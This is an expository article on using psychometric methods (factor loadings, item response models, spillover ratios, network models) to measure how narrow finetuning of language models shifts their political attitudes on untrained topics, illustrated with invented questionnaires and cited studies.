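# Measuring how far a narrow training signal spreads across a model's attitudes

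## Narrow training, attitudes and latent traits

Finetuning is the further training of a language model on a small, chosen dataset. Companies use it to fit a general-purpose model to a subject, a house style or a set of policies. Its effects often extend beyond the dataset's subject, so a model trained on one political topic also answers differently on others. Researchers can measure how far the change spreads without knowing what has changed. It could be the model's position on a general dimension such as left to right, a few unconnected opinions, or just the way it responds to questions. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures people through tests and questionnaires, has long dealt with the same problem and supplies most of the vocabulary for discussing it.

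In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 200 technical economics questions with pro-market answers. For example, the answer to a question about the best tax base for raising revenue dwells, in dry academic prose, on the efficiency costs of taxing profits and capital income. The dataset covered only economics, but the finetuned model's answers to questions about criminal justice were 0.32 further to the right than before, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

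### Items, scores and spread

An item is one question or statement that a researcher puts to a respondent, together with the rule for scoring the answer. The rule matters as much as the wording. Some researchers ask for a number on an agreement scale and use it as the score. Others let the model write freely and have a second language model grade the text. The grader in the economics case placed each answer somewhere between right and left. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the grader label each answer either left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1). With only two labels, a model could go from mildly to strongly right-wing on a question without its score changing.

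A model's answers vary between runs, so researchers usually ask each question several times and average the scores. The raw shift on an item is the finetuned model's average score minus the base model's. "Base model" here means the model before the finetuning under study, even if that model had already been trained as an assistant.

Target topics are the ones the training data covers, and all others are non-target topics. Spread is how much the model's attitudes on non-target topics change from the base model to the finetuned one. The spillover ratio is the average change on non-target topics divided by the average change on target topics. A ratio of 0.5 means that attitudes on non-target topics moved half as far, on average, as attitudes on target topics.

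### What the word "attitude" assumes

Saying that the pro-market model became more conservative describes a change in its attitudes. For measurement purposes, an attitude is a respondent's tendency to favour or oppose something, inferred from its answers. The term does not imply that the respondent has inner beliefs.

Dispositionalism in philosophy is a related but more demanding idea. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, believing or desiring something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Some versions also include dispositions to have conscious experiences, but measuring attitudes requires only dispositions to answer questions in certain ways.

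It does require some regularity in the answers, though, which can be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about each of several hundred cases, for instance whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single hidden number per case and checked whether the number inferred from some answers predicted the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the models believe anything. Their cases also concerned yes-or-no facts, so the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about political opinion.

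Narrow finetuning may make a model's answers less consistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question 20 times and had a judge model sort the replies into mutually incompatible positions. Ordinary frontier models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, while a model finetuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4. Left- and right-leaning economics models also contradicted themselves more than their base model did, until the researchers mixed innocuous material into the training data. The questions were mostly about safety, practical advice and the model itself, so it remains unclear how much the economics models waver on political items. Inconsistency matters for measurement because an average of 3 on a five-point scale can come from a model that always answers 3 or from one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the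 other half, and it is doubtful whether the second model has an attitude on the matter at all.

### A questionnaire of six statements

A latent trait is a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly but is assumed to influence the answers to many items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to take several imperfect measurements of the same trait. Each measurement has its own errors, such as those caused by confusing phrasing or a tired participant, but they should all share some signal and therefore correlate.

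The small questionnaire below and its numbers are invented. A respondent rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The latent trait is left-right position, with higher values further right and zero set at the base model's position.

| Short name | Statement | Role | Intercept | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Lower taxes on company profits benefit everyone. | Economics (target) | 2.7 | +1.1 |
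| Rents | Rent controls do more harm than good. | Economics (target) | 3.1 | +0.9 |
| Sentences | Burglars should get longer prison sentences. | Criminal justice (non-target) | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Environment | Environmental protection has gone too far. | Environment (non-target) | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Puzzles | Jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. | Apolitical control | 3.8 | 0 |
| Rehabilitation | Prisons should put rehabilitation before punishment. | Criminal justice (non-target), reverse-keyed | 3.6 | −0.6 |

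The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The base model is at zero, so the intercepts are also its average answers. The factor loading is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. A model one unit further right than the base model would therefore be expected to answer the statement on sentences at 3.0 instead of 2.4. The same shift changes the expected answer on profits almost three times as much as the one on environment, and does not change the one on puzzles.

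Keying is the direction of an item. Agreement signals more of the trait on a forward-keyed item and less on a reverse-keyed one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate this with two statements from a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Before researchers add up the items, they flip the reverse-keyed answers, so that a 5 counts as a 1. The rehabilitation statement is in the questionnaire to catch a respondent that agrees with everything, and so would endorse both longer sentences and rehabilitation before punishment. Meyer and colleagues point out that many widely used instruments have few or no reverse-keyed items.

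*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes reliability, the consistency of results, from validity, whether a test measures what its makers intend. Reliability alone can make a questionnaire look better than it is. For example, a model that answers 4 to every statement in a political questionnaire is perfectly consistent, but its score does not measure its political views.

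Any comparison of two models on the trait also assumes that the intercepts and loadings are the same for both, a condition called measurement invariance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes it, in a primer for machine-learning readers, as the property that an instrument measures the same construct in two samples. It can fail through differential item functioning, where respondents with the same trait level differ in their expected answers to an item.

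A similar problem arises over time in medicine. Patients in treatment may change how they understand or calibrate the questions, which *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* calls a "response shift". *Response shift after coronary revascularization* found two small instances in patients treated to restore blood flow to the heart. The intercept of the vitality measure fell, so patients tended to score lower at the same level of health, and another measure's loading on physical health rose. Similarly, a model finetuned on 200 answers of economics prose might take "harm" in the rents statement to mean lost efficiency, and agree more strongly for that reason alone.

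### Four explanations of one shift

Suppose someone finetunes the base model on pro-market economics and gives it the questionnaire again. Its average score rises by 1.0 on the two economics statements and by 0.5 on the statements about sentences and environment, so the spillover ratio is 0.5. At least four different changes in the model would produce these figures.

The model may have moved one unit to the right on a general trait, changing each answer by its loading on that trait. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat lean towards a similar explanation of their own results, in which the model infers a latent ideological identity from the training answers and applies it elsewhere.

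Alternatively, several separate attitudes may have shifted. Training on economics may have changed the model's attitudes on criminal justice too, perhaps because pro-market and tough-on-crime opinions often occur together in the text the model first learned from, while leaving its attitudes on the environment unchanged. Separate shifts like these can occur alongside a general one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, looked inside networks for both general political components and topic-specific ones.

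The figures could also be due to response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option label regardless of the item's content. If finetuning made the model half a point readier to agree with anything, its scores for sentences, environment, puzzles and rehabilitation would all rise by 0.5. The bias need not favour agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" in English, largely regardless of whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

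The remaining possibility is that the model's refusals, format-following or general competence changed. For example, the finetuned model might decline every political question outside economics, and the researcher might record each refusal as a 3, the midpoint. The score on sentences would then rise from 2.4 to 3.0 and the score on environment from 2.6 to 3.0, although the model had expressed no new opinion on either.

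| Change in the raw answer | General trait moved | Separate attitudes moved | Response bias changed | Refusals scored as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Environment | +0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| *Average of these two* | *+0.5* | *+0.5* | *+0.5* | *+0.5* |
| Puzzles | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Rehabilitation | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

The average row alone isn't enough to choose between the columns, because averaging discards how the change fell across the items. More topics of the same sort would make the average more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity. In the separate rows, the control and the reverse-keyed statement expose the response bias, and the gap between sentences and environment is evidence against a pure trait movement in the second column. The separate rows are still not conclusive, since separate attitudes could happen to move in the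 same proportions as the loadings. Medical statisticians work from separate measures for a similar reason. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* splits the change in patients' mean scores into true change and the parts that come from altered intercepts and loadings.

The refusal column matches the trait column in every row, partly because the numbers are invented. But the two could also match in real data, because a left-leaning base model will tend to answer furthest from the midpoint on the items that depend most on the trait. If refusals are scored at the midpoint, a model that stops answering can look just like one that has drifted back to the centre, and the two can be distinguished only by counting refusals. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, therefore records whether an assistant takes a position separately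 from what position it takes. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT engaged and mirrored each user's politics, while Google's Gemma declined to take sides with almost every user and would have looked moderate if its refusals had been scored at the midpoint.

Finetuning can change how a model answers in ways other than refusal. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the base model put at least 95 per cent probability on a single digit for all but one of nine political questions. After finetuning on support for teams from particular US regions, the ratings spread over more of the scale, sometimes around a new centre, and some of the models' explanations were irrelevant or contradictory. A shifted mean in such a model may reflect both opinion and confusion. A competence test can partly check for confusion. The economics models of Graham, Stevinson and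 Barsheshat stayed within one percentage point of their base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a general collapse is unlikely. This result does not rule out the self-contradiction described above, because the economics models in that later study also kept their mathematics scores.

A change in how a model answers can even look like an improvement. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that finetuning models on one topic of an opinion survey brought them closer to the distribution of people's answers on virtually all the other topics. The paper attributes this to overlap between the topics. But the models could also have learned how people's answers are typically spread across a set of options, which would carry over to any survey question without shifting the models' views left or right.

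### Predicting answers on an untested topic

The difference matters most for prediction. Suppose a firm has finetuned a model to tutor economics students and wants to know how it will handle questions about immigration, which nobody tested. If the training shifted a general trait, the firm can estimate how strongly immigration items depend on that trait, for instance from other models, and forecast the direction and rough size of the change. If it shifted separate attitudes, the firm can infer little about immigration from the result on prison sentences and has to test immigration directly.

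If training has produced a response bias, the forecast depends on the wording of the question. The tutor will agree more with "immigration should fall" and also more with "immigration should rise", while its essays on the subject may not change. If the tutor has instead begun to refuse or give incoherent answers, the firm should expect more such responses on immigration, and an estimate of its political lean would be irrelevant.

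Testing more topics leaves fewer gaps, but no list covers everything users will ask. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat chose their evaluation categories by hand and acknowledge that they cannot detect shifts on dimensions they did not anticipate. Predicting those shifts requires an explanation of why the tested answers changed.

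## What a shift in one trait predicts for each item

If finetuning has only moved a model along a general trait, the change on each item should be proportional to that item's loading on the trait. This is a much more specific prediction than "the model moved to the right on average", and a few answers can be enough to contradict it.

### The linear factor model

The prediction follows from the linear factor model, which writes the answer to item j as

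yⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼθ + εⱼ

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the trait, τⱼ (tau) is the item's intercept, and λⱼ (lambda) is its loading. The last term, εⱼ (epsilon), is an error that averages to zero, such as variation between runs of the same model.

Suppose finetuning moves the trait from θ₀ to θ₁ and also changes the answer to item j by some amount δⱼ (delta) for reasons specific to that item. The expected answer was τⱼ + λⱼθ₀ before training and is τⱼ + λⱼθ₁ + δⱼ afterwards. Subtracting the first from the second removes the intercept and leaves

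expected change in item j = λⱼΔθ + δⱼ

where Δθ stands for θ₁ − θ₀. All the items share one Δθ, whereas each has a δⱼ of its own.

The pure trait account sets every δⱼ to zero. If that account is wrong, the δs include whatever else the training did, such as creating a new opinion on one subject or making the model more likely to agree. They also include any change in an item's intercept or loading, which *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) counts among the effects a treatment can have. A researcher has to put some limit on the δs, because otherwise the equation can fit any data by setting Δθ to zero and each δⱼ to the observed change.

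### Fitting a line through the changes

A simple check is to plot each item's change against its loading and fit a regression line. The slope estimates Δθ. The line's height at a loading of zero estimates any change common to all items, including those unrelated to the trait. The residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the line, show how far each item's change differs from what the line predicts.

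The table applies this to three invented sets of changes on the same four items.

| Loading of item | Trait pattern | Uniform pattern | Local pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| *Slope of fitted line* | *0.5* | *0* | *0.5* |
| *Height at zero loading* | *0* | *0.30* | *−0.10* |
| *Largest residual* | *0* | *0* | *0.20* |

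In the trait pattern, each item's change is half its loading. The points all fall on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5, which is what a shift of Δθ = 0.5 would produce.

The uniform pattern also fits a line perfectly, but the line is flat. The control item moved as much as the most political item, so the trait explains none of the change. This result depends on estimating the intercept from the data. A researcher who assumed that unrelated items cannot change, and forced the line through the origin, would get a slope of 0.43 from the same four numbers and might report a sizeable move to the right.

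The local pattern is more misleading, because its slope is 0.5, the same as in the trait pattern, even though only the first item changed. The correlation between loadings and changes is 0.77. The first item has the highest loading, so its change raises the slope of the fitted line. The poor fit shows in the residuals, since the line predicts a rise of 0.20 on the second item, which did not change. In a finetuning study, the trained item is likely to have a high loading, because researchers tend to train on the topics that define the trait best. A sensible precaution is to leave the target items out of the regression. Without the first item, the slope falls to zero in the local pattern but stays at 0.5 in the trait pattern.

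The check works only if the loadings differ. If every item had a loading of 0.6, a shift in the trait and a general readiness to agree would both raise all the answers equally. Control items and reverse-keyed items help because they extend the range of loadings to zero and below. Random error in the loadings flattens the slope, because the loadings are the horizontal variable in the regression. Some scatter around the line is inevitable, so a residual is evidence of a real δⱼ only if it is larger than the run-to-run variation in the model's answers would produce.

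### Items answered yes or no

A straight line suits a rating scale tolerably well, but not a probability, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For yes-or-no items, psychometricians use item response models instead. The two-parameter version is

P(yes on item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

The discrimination, aⱼ, is the equivalent of a loading. The larger it is, the more sharply the probability changes with the trait. The difficulty, bⱼ, is the trait position at which yes and no are equally likely. The term "difficulty" comes from school tests, where a difficult question is one that only able pupils are likely to answer correctly.

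The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no, are a linear function of the trait. They equal aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), so a shift of Δθ in the trait changes them by aⱼΔθ. The change is therefore proportional to the item's discrimination, aⱼ, when measured in log-odds, but not when measured in percentage points. Suppose two items both have a discrimination of 1, and a model says yes to the first 50 per cent of the time and to the second 95 per cent of the time. If the trait rises by one unit, the first figure rises to 73 per cent and the second only to 98. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* that analysts who work in percentage points will mistake such a difference for a real difference between items.

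Predicting the effect of a shift on each item is difficult with language models, because many of their answers are close to one extreme. If a base model says yes in all 20 runs, the researcher knows that the log-odds are high but not how high, and so cannot predict how much a given shift should change the answers. Two remedies help. The researcher can use the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, where the developer makes them available, or choose items on which the base model gives both answers fairly often. Rating scales have a milder form of this problem, because an answer that starts at 4.8 out of 5 can rise by at most 0.2.

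### Choosing a unit for the trait

The answers don't determine the scale or direction of θ. Doubling every trait position and halving every loading leaves the predictions unchanged. So does reversing the signs of both, which makes high values mean left. Readers therefore can't interpret a report that a model moved "0.5 units to the right" without a definition of the unit.

One way to set the trait's unit is to borrow it from a particular item. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, set one item's loading to 1 and compare this to measuring a distance in kilometres because one of the instruments reads in kilometres. In the invented questionnaire, the statement on company profits had a loading of 1.1. Setting it to 1 rescales the loadings for rents, sentences and environment to about 0.82, 0.55 and 0.36, and one unit of the trait becomes the shift that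 raises agreement on profits by one point.

Researchers more commonly express effects in standard deviations. Fu and Green object that the standard deviation depends on the sample, so two studies with the same true effect can report different figures if one measures more noisily. Noise inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the standardised effect. In simulations, Gilbert's *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* found that this shrinkage mattered more than the choice of how to weight the items. For language models, researchers must also decide which population's standard deviation to use. A shift of half a standard deviation among survey respondents could be many standard deviations among commercial chatbots if the chatbots' scores are close together.

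The spillover ratio avoids this problem because dividing one average change by another cancels the unit, but it depends on which items the researcher chooses. If only the trait moved, Δθ drops out and the ratio equals the average loading of the non-target items divided by the average loading of the target items. In the trait pattern above, with the first item as the target and the next two as non-target items, the ratio is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. If the researcher had picked non-target items with loadings of 0.9, the same training would have given a ratio of 1. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about how far the training spread because they asked different questions. The ratio also provides another test of the trait account, since stronger training should enlarge all the changes but leave the ratio unchanged.

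Fu and Green (2026) address comparisons between studies in a second paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*. They consider two experiments with identical effects on a latent outcome and identical measures except for one. Averages and principal components, a standard technique for condensing many variables into one, can produce different estimates in the two experiments, and did so in simulations. Their remedy requires at least one benchmark item common to both experiments. A "bridge function" estimated from the data, which need not be linear, converts every other measure to the benchmark's scale before the analyst combines them. Researchers studying finetuned models can easily apply this lesson by including a few questions with identical wording and scoring in every study.

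### The exclusion restriction

The δs are also a problem in political scientists' experiments on people. In *Causal Inference with Latent Outcomes*, Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen (2024) study treatments meant to change something unobserved, such as a value or an attitude. They call the change in this quantity the latent treatment effect, which corresponds to Δθ here. Recovering it requires an exclusion restriction, which means the treatment must affect the answers only through the latent quantity. In the notation above, every δⱼ must be zero, at least on average.

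According to a summary, *Measuring Causal Effects When Outcomes Are Hidden* estimates the effect directly from the item responses with an item response model. The usual alternative, computing a score for each respondent and then comparing the scores, tended to underestimate the effect in the paper's simulations. The direct method gave unbiased estimates when the assumptions held. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) also assumes that treatment affects the observed data only through the latent outcome.

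Such methods measure the shift in a trait well when there is good reason to believe that the trait is what shifted, but for finetuning that is in dispute. The assumption that answers change only through the trait is least plausible for the target items, because a model trained on 200 answers about taxation has practised answering questions about taxation, whether or not the trait shifted.

### Where the loadings come from

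Fu and Green (2025) show two ways to estimate another item's loading when the first item's loading is set to 1. One is to divide the treatment's effect on that item by its effect on the first item. The other ignores the treatment and uses a third item, dividing the third item's covariance with that item by the third item's covariance with the first.

Only the second way can test the trait account, because loadings taken from the shifts are always proportional to the shifts. In the local pattern, for example, changes of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 give loadings of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A "trait" with those loadings explains the result perfectly, but it is only the first item under another name. Comparing the two estimates is still useful. If they differ markedly, Fu and Green conclude that at least one assumption is wrong, perhaps the exclusion restriction or the assumption that the items' errors are unrelated.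 The analyst can then report the effect on each item separately.

Estimating covariances requires respondents who differ from one another. Repeated runs of a single model rarely work, because each question usually starts a fresh conversation, so run 7's answer on taxes has no connection to its answer on prisons. The loadings therefore have to come from a population of respondents, and the choice of population changes which question the analysis answers.

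Loadings from surveys of people describe how human opinions go together. Researchers can use them to test whether training moved the model in the direction in which people differ. This test makes sense if the model learned its associations from human writing, but a failure would show only that the model does not follow the human pattern. The model might still have a trait that links the items differently.

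Loadings estimated from a population of models reflect whatever makes those models differ, which could include their makers' policies on political questions or a tendency to choose one end of a scale. Suppose three political items have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 when estimated from people, but 0.5 each when estimated from models. If a finetuned model then moves by 0.3 on every item, the trait account fails under the human loadings, which predict unequal shifts, but succeeds under the model loadings, with a trait shift of 0.6. If the jigsaw statement from the questionnaire also had a loading of 0.5 among models, the supposed trait would look much more like a habit of agreeing.

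Loadings estimated from other finetunes are the closest match to the question of spread. A researcher could train, say, 30 versions of one base model on 30 unrelated topics, estimate which answers tend to move together, and test the result on a 31st version. These loadings should forecast best because they describe movement caused by training. They are also the most likely to include side effects common to all finetunes, such as shorter or less consistent answers, so they could forecast well even if the shift being forecast was not political.

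### A test that can reject the trait

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022) show in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* that even if one factor accounts for the correlations among a set of items, changes to the items need not work through that factor. They distinguish a basic factor model, which only describes how the items vary together, from a structural one, in which outside influences affect the items only through the factor and the items have no effects of their own. A treatment might change two items and leave the others alone even though a one-factor model had fitted all of them well beforehand.

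Under the structural version, the treatment's effect on an item divided by that item's loading must be the same for every item, which is the proportional pattern again. Researchers can check this without observing the factor. In the trait pattern above, the quotient is 0.5 for each political item, while in the local pattern it is 0.56 for the first item and zero for the next two.

Their first test estimates the loadings from the correlations among at least three items and allows for uncertainty in those estimates. They applied it to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely cited questionnaire of five statements, using death within four years as the outside variable for 12,135 participants in an American study of older adults. The theorem covers outcomes as well as treatments, because a structural factor must account for any relationship between the items and another variable.

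An earlier analysis of the same study had found that, for four of the statements, the most satisfied people were 15 to 28 per cent less likely to die than the least satisfied. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was only 2 per cent. The test statistic was 57, but it would have been about 4 if the factor were structural. Satisfaction with life, as the scale measures it, is therefore not a single quantity with uniform effects, even though the scale does very well by conventional standards. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider it useful as a summary.

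Their second test doesn't use loadings, but it needs at least three conditions, such as a base model and two finetunes. If each finetune moves only the trait, the two sets of changes must be proportional. For example, if an economics finetune changes three items by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a second finetune could change them by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, but not by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. This test also rejected the single factor on the life satisfaction data, with groups formed from survival and physical activity.

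Without loadings, the test can show that more than one thing moved, but if only one thing moved, it cannot show that the thing was political position. If one finetune raises every answer by 0.3 and another raises every answer by 0.1, the changes are scaled copies of each other, just as they would be if only political position had shifted, so they pass the test. Researchers still need loadings or control items to tell these cases apart.

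Rejecting the one-trait model also doesn't establish what happened instead. Two traits may have shifted, such as economic and social conservatism. The expected change in each item is then the sum of two products, each a loading times a shift, and a regression on both sets of loadings should fit. But adding traits soon makes the model impossible to reject, since with as many traits as items it can fit any pattern. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that passing a single test is weak support, and that confidence should grow only if the proportions hold across many treatments and outcomes.

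A researcher can collect 100,000 answers from a language model overnight. With a sample that large, the test will reject the trait account for departures far too small to matter in practice, so the size of the residuals is more informative than the p-value. The answers also describe only one finetuned model. Researchers need to repeat the training run to learn whether the same data would have the same effect again.

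### Item-level effects in randomised trials

Gilbert and colleagues examined how often real interventions shift all the items of a questionnaire evenly. They reanalysed 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million item responses in all. Their model gives each item its own effect, which is the average effect plus a deviation. The deviation is equivalent to differential item functioning caused by the treatment, and it corresponds to δⱼ.

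Trials varied greatly in how evenly the treatment affected different items. A trial in Bangladesh that promoted masks against COVID-19 had nearly the same effect on every symptom, because masks work by preventing infections and an infection is the shared cause of its symptoms. In an American trial that tested vocabulary, the effects differed widely from word to word, and one word showed a gain of more than three standard deviations, possibly because the lessons had taught it. Data modelled on trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, fell in between. The drugs improved mood more than physical symptoms such as loss of appetite, and the difference between the mood items and the rest accounted for about half of the variation between items.

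*Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with the Explanatory Item Response Model* (Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, 2023) describes one of the trials, which resembles a study of spread. In it, 7,797 pupils in 110 schools had science lessons, and one group then received extra lessons that applied the ideas to social studies. The reading test that followed used three passages at increasing distance from the science lessons. The researchers expected the most benefit on the middle passage, about a mission to Mars, because the extra lessons had covered a mission to the Moon. The passage an item belonged to explained about 90 per cent of the variation in item effects, a pattern that a single reading comprehension score would have almost entirely hidden.

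Some of the variation across the 75 datasets may be weaker evidence against latent traits than it appears. The analysis used a one-parameter item response model, which assumes that all items have the same discrimination. If a treatment moved only the trait but some items were more sensitive to it than others, the difference in sensitivity would appear in the estimates as a difference in item effects. Separating the two requires a model with loadings that vary between items. Effects in opposite directions are harder to explain this way, because a shift in a single trait cannot raise one forward-keyed item and lower another.

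Uneven effects also make the average less certain than it seems. The usual standard error covers only the choice of respondents. Gilbert and colleagues add the choice of items:

standard error = √(V + σ² / I)

V is the usual variance of the estimated average effect, σ is the standard deviation of the item effects and I is the number of items. In the most extreme of their datasets, the corrected standard error was more than four times the usual one, equivalent to cutting the sample to less than a sixteenth of its size. More respondents reduce V but not the second term, σ²/I. In finetuning studies, asking 20 questions 1,000 times each may therefore be hardly better than asking them 50 times each, whereas asking 200 questions would help a great deal. An effect of 0.3 with a usual standard error of 0.1 is no longer statistically significant after the correction if σ is at least 0.52 with 20 items,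 or at least 0.37 with 10.

The same quantities can be used to forecast the effect on an untested item. With many respondents and many items, about 95 per cent of new items should show effects within 1.96σ of the average. If a finetune moves answers to the right by 0.3 on average and σ is 0.2, the range runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so the answer to an untested item could move slightly to the left. In the antidepressant data, the corresponding range included a worsening of some symptoms. These forecasts assume that the new item comes from the same pool as the old ones, which is doubtful if the old items concern economic and penal policy and the new one concerns immigration.

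### Attitudes that influence one another

The main alternative to the latent trait model is a network model, in which attitudes affect each other directly instead of sharing a common cause. Someone who comes to distrust the state because of taxes may therefore want less environmental regulation, and the two opinions end up correlated.

Correlations alone are poor at distinguishing a latent variable from a network of interacting elements. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) uses the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and in which each element is in one of two states and tends to align with the elements linked to it. Data from such a network generally fit a latent-variable model even though the network contains no latent variable. The network interpretation assumes that the links are actual interactions, not just correlations.

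*Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) applies the idea to the beliefs and feelings that make up a political attitude. It notes that an element at the centre of the network would appear in a factor model as an item with a high loading, and a densely connected network would appear as a high average loading. The density of the network correlated almost perfectly with how much the attitude affected people's votes. The paper argues that a model in which the items measure a latent attitude with error would not predict this. However, the finding concerns the link between attitudes and behaviour, and does not show how changing one attitude affects the rest of the network. Experiments are more useful than surveys for studying that.

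Suppose four attitudes form a line, from taxes through prison sentences and immigration to the environment, and each passes half of its change to the next, in either direction. Finetuning that moves the attitude to taxes by 0.8 will then move sentences by 0.4, immigration by 0.2 and the environment by 0.1. A single latent trait with loadings in those proportions would explain these changes equally well. But if finetuning a fresh copy of the base model moves the attitude to the environment by 0.8, immigration will move by 0.4 and sentences by 0.2. Immigration now moves more than sentences, although neither was a target in either experiment. A single trait cannot produce this reversal, whatever its loadings, because the ratio between two items' changes would stay the same wherever the training starts.

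Two traits could also produce such a reversal, so it is evidence against a single trait but doesn't establish a network. Training on more topics would help distinguish these explanations, because two traits can only produce mixtures of the same two patterns of change, while a sparse network can produce a new pattern for each starting point. Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, would also help. If the influence spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the item on sentences should begin to move before the item on the environment. If it comes from a trait, the two items should move together and differ only in how far they move.

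A third experiment would train the model on taxes while also training it to keep its original answers on criminal sentencing. If attitudes are linked as in the line above, the change should not reach immigration or the environment. The result would be hard to interpret, because the extra training might keep the sentencing answers the same by pulling the whole trait back, and then the distant attitudes would not change under either account.

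The network idea also needs some adjustment for language models. People can keep revising their opinions for weeks after an argument about taxes, but a finetuned model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Any influence of one attitude on another must therefore occur during training or while the model is composing an answer.

The two accounts make more similar predictions as the network grows denser. If every attitude influences every other equally strongly, changing one shifts all the rest by the same amount, as a shift in a trait with equal loadings would. In that case, someone who only wants to forecast the answers on immigration can use either account.

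## Surveys of people: how political and moral attitudes group into factors

To forecast a trait's effects, a researcher needs loadings from some population of respondents. People are the best-understood population, because political scientists and psychologists have surveyed their attitudes for decades. These researchers still disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe the answers, and the number affects how far a finetuned model appears to have moved.

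### From correlations to factors

Everett (2013), in *The 12 Item Social and Economic Conservatism Scale (SECS)*, asked 291 American adults to rate how positive they felt about 14 political words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings of four of these terms correlated.

| | Religion | Traditional marriage | Gun ownership | Limited government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1 | | | |
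| Traditional marriage | 0.58 | 1 | | |
| Gun ownership | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | |
| Limited government | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 1 |

Factor analysis finds a small number of latent traits, called factors, that could have produced such a table. Suppose a single factor, general conservatism, lay behind all four ratings. If the ratings are expressed in standard deviations, the correlation between any two items should then equal the product of their loadings. An analyst can check this by splitting the items into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations. All three possible splits should give the same answer, because each product contains every loading once. Pairing religion with marriage and guns with limited government gives 0.58 × 0.54, or 0.31. The other two splits give 0.06 and 0.03. This gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 291, so at least two factors are needed to explain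 the correlations among these four items.

The simplest form of extraction finds the weighted sum of the items that has the largest variance, with the overall size of the weights fixed. It then finds the sum that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. The variance of each sum is its eigenvalue, on a scale where each item has a variance of 1. The first two eigenvalues for the table are 2.02 and 1.13, and the other two add up to 0.85. All four items have positive weights in the first sum, so it resembles general conservatism. In the second, religion and marriage have weights of the opposite sign to guns and limited government.

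Researchers usually then rotate the factors, redrawing the axes so that each item loads mainly on one. Here, rotation turns the general factor and the contrast into a social factor (religion and marriage) and an economic one (guns and limited government). Both versions reproduce the correlations equally well, so the table can't show whether people have a general left-right position plus a smaller secondary difference, or separate but correlated social and economic positions.

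Choosing the number of factors also takes some judgement. A common rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor below that captures less variance than a single item. For the 12 items in Everett's final scale, this rule gives three factors, with eigenvalues of 5.21, 1.60 and 1.01. The third consists of only two items, patriotism and the military. The scree test, which plots the eigenvalues in order and stops where the curve flattens, gives two factors, the number Everett chose.

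Another check is to compare the data with a shuffled copy. Hare, Highton and Jones (2021), in *The Space of American Public Opinion*, shuffled the answers to each question among the respondents, which breaks any connection between questions but keeps the mix of answers to each one. A dimension is worth keeping only if adding it improves the fit to the real data more than it improves the fit to the shuffled data.

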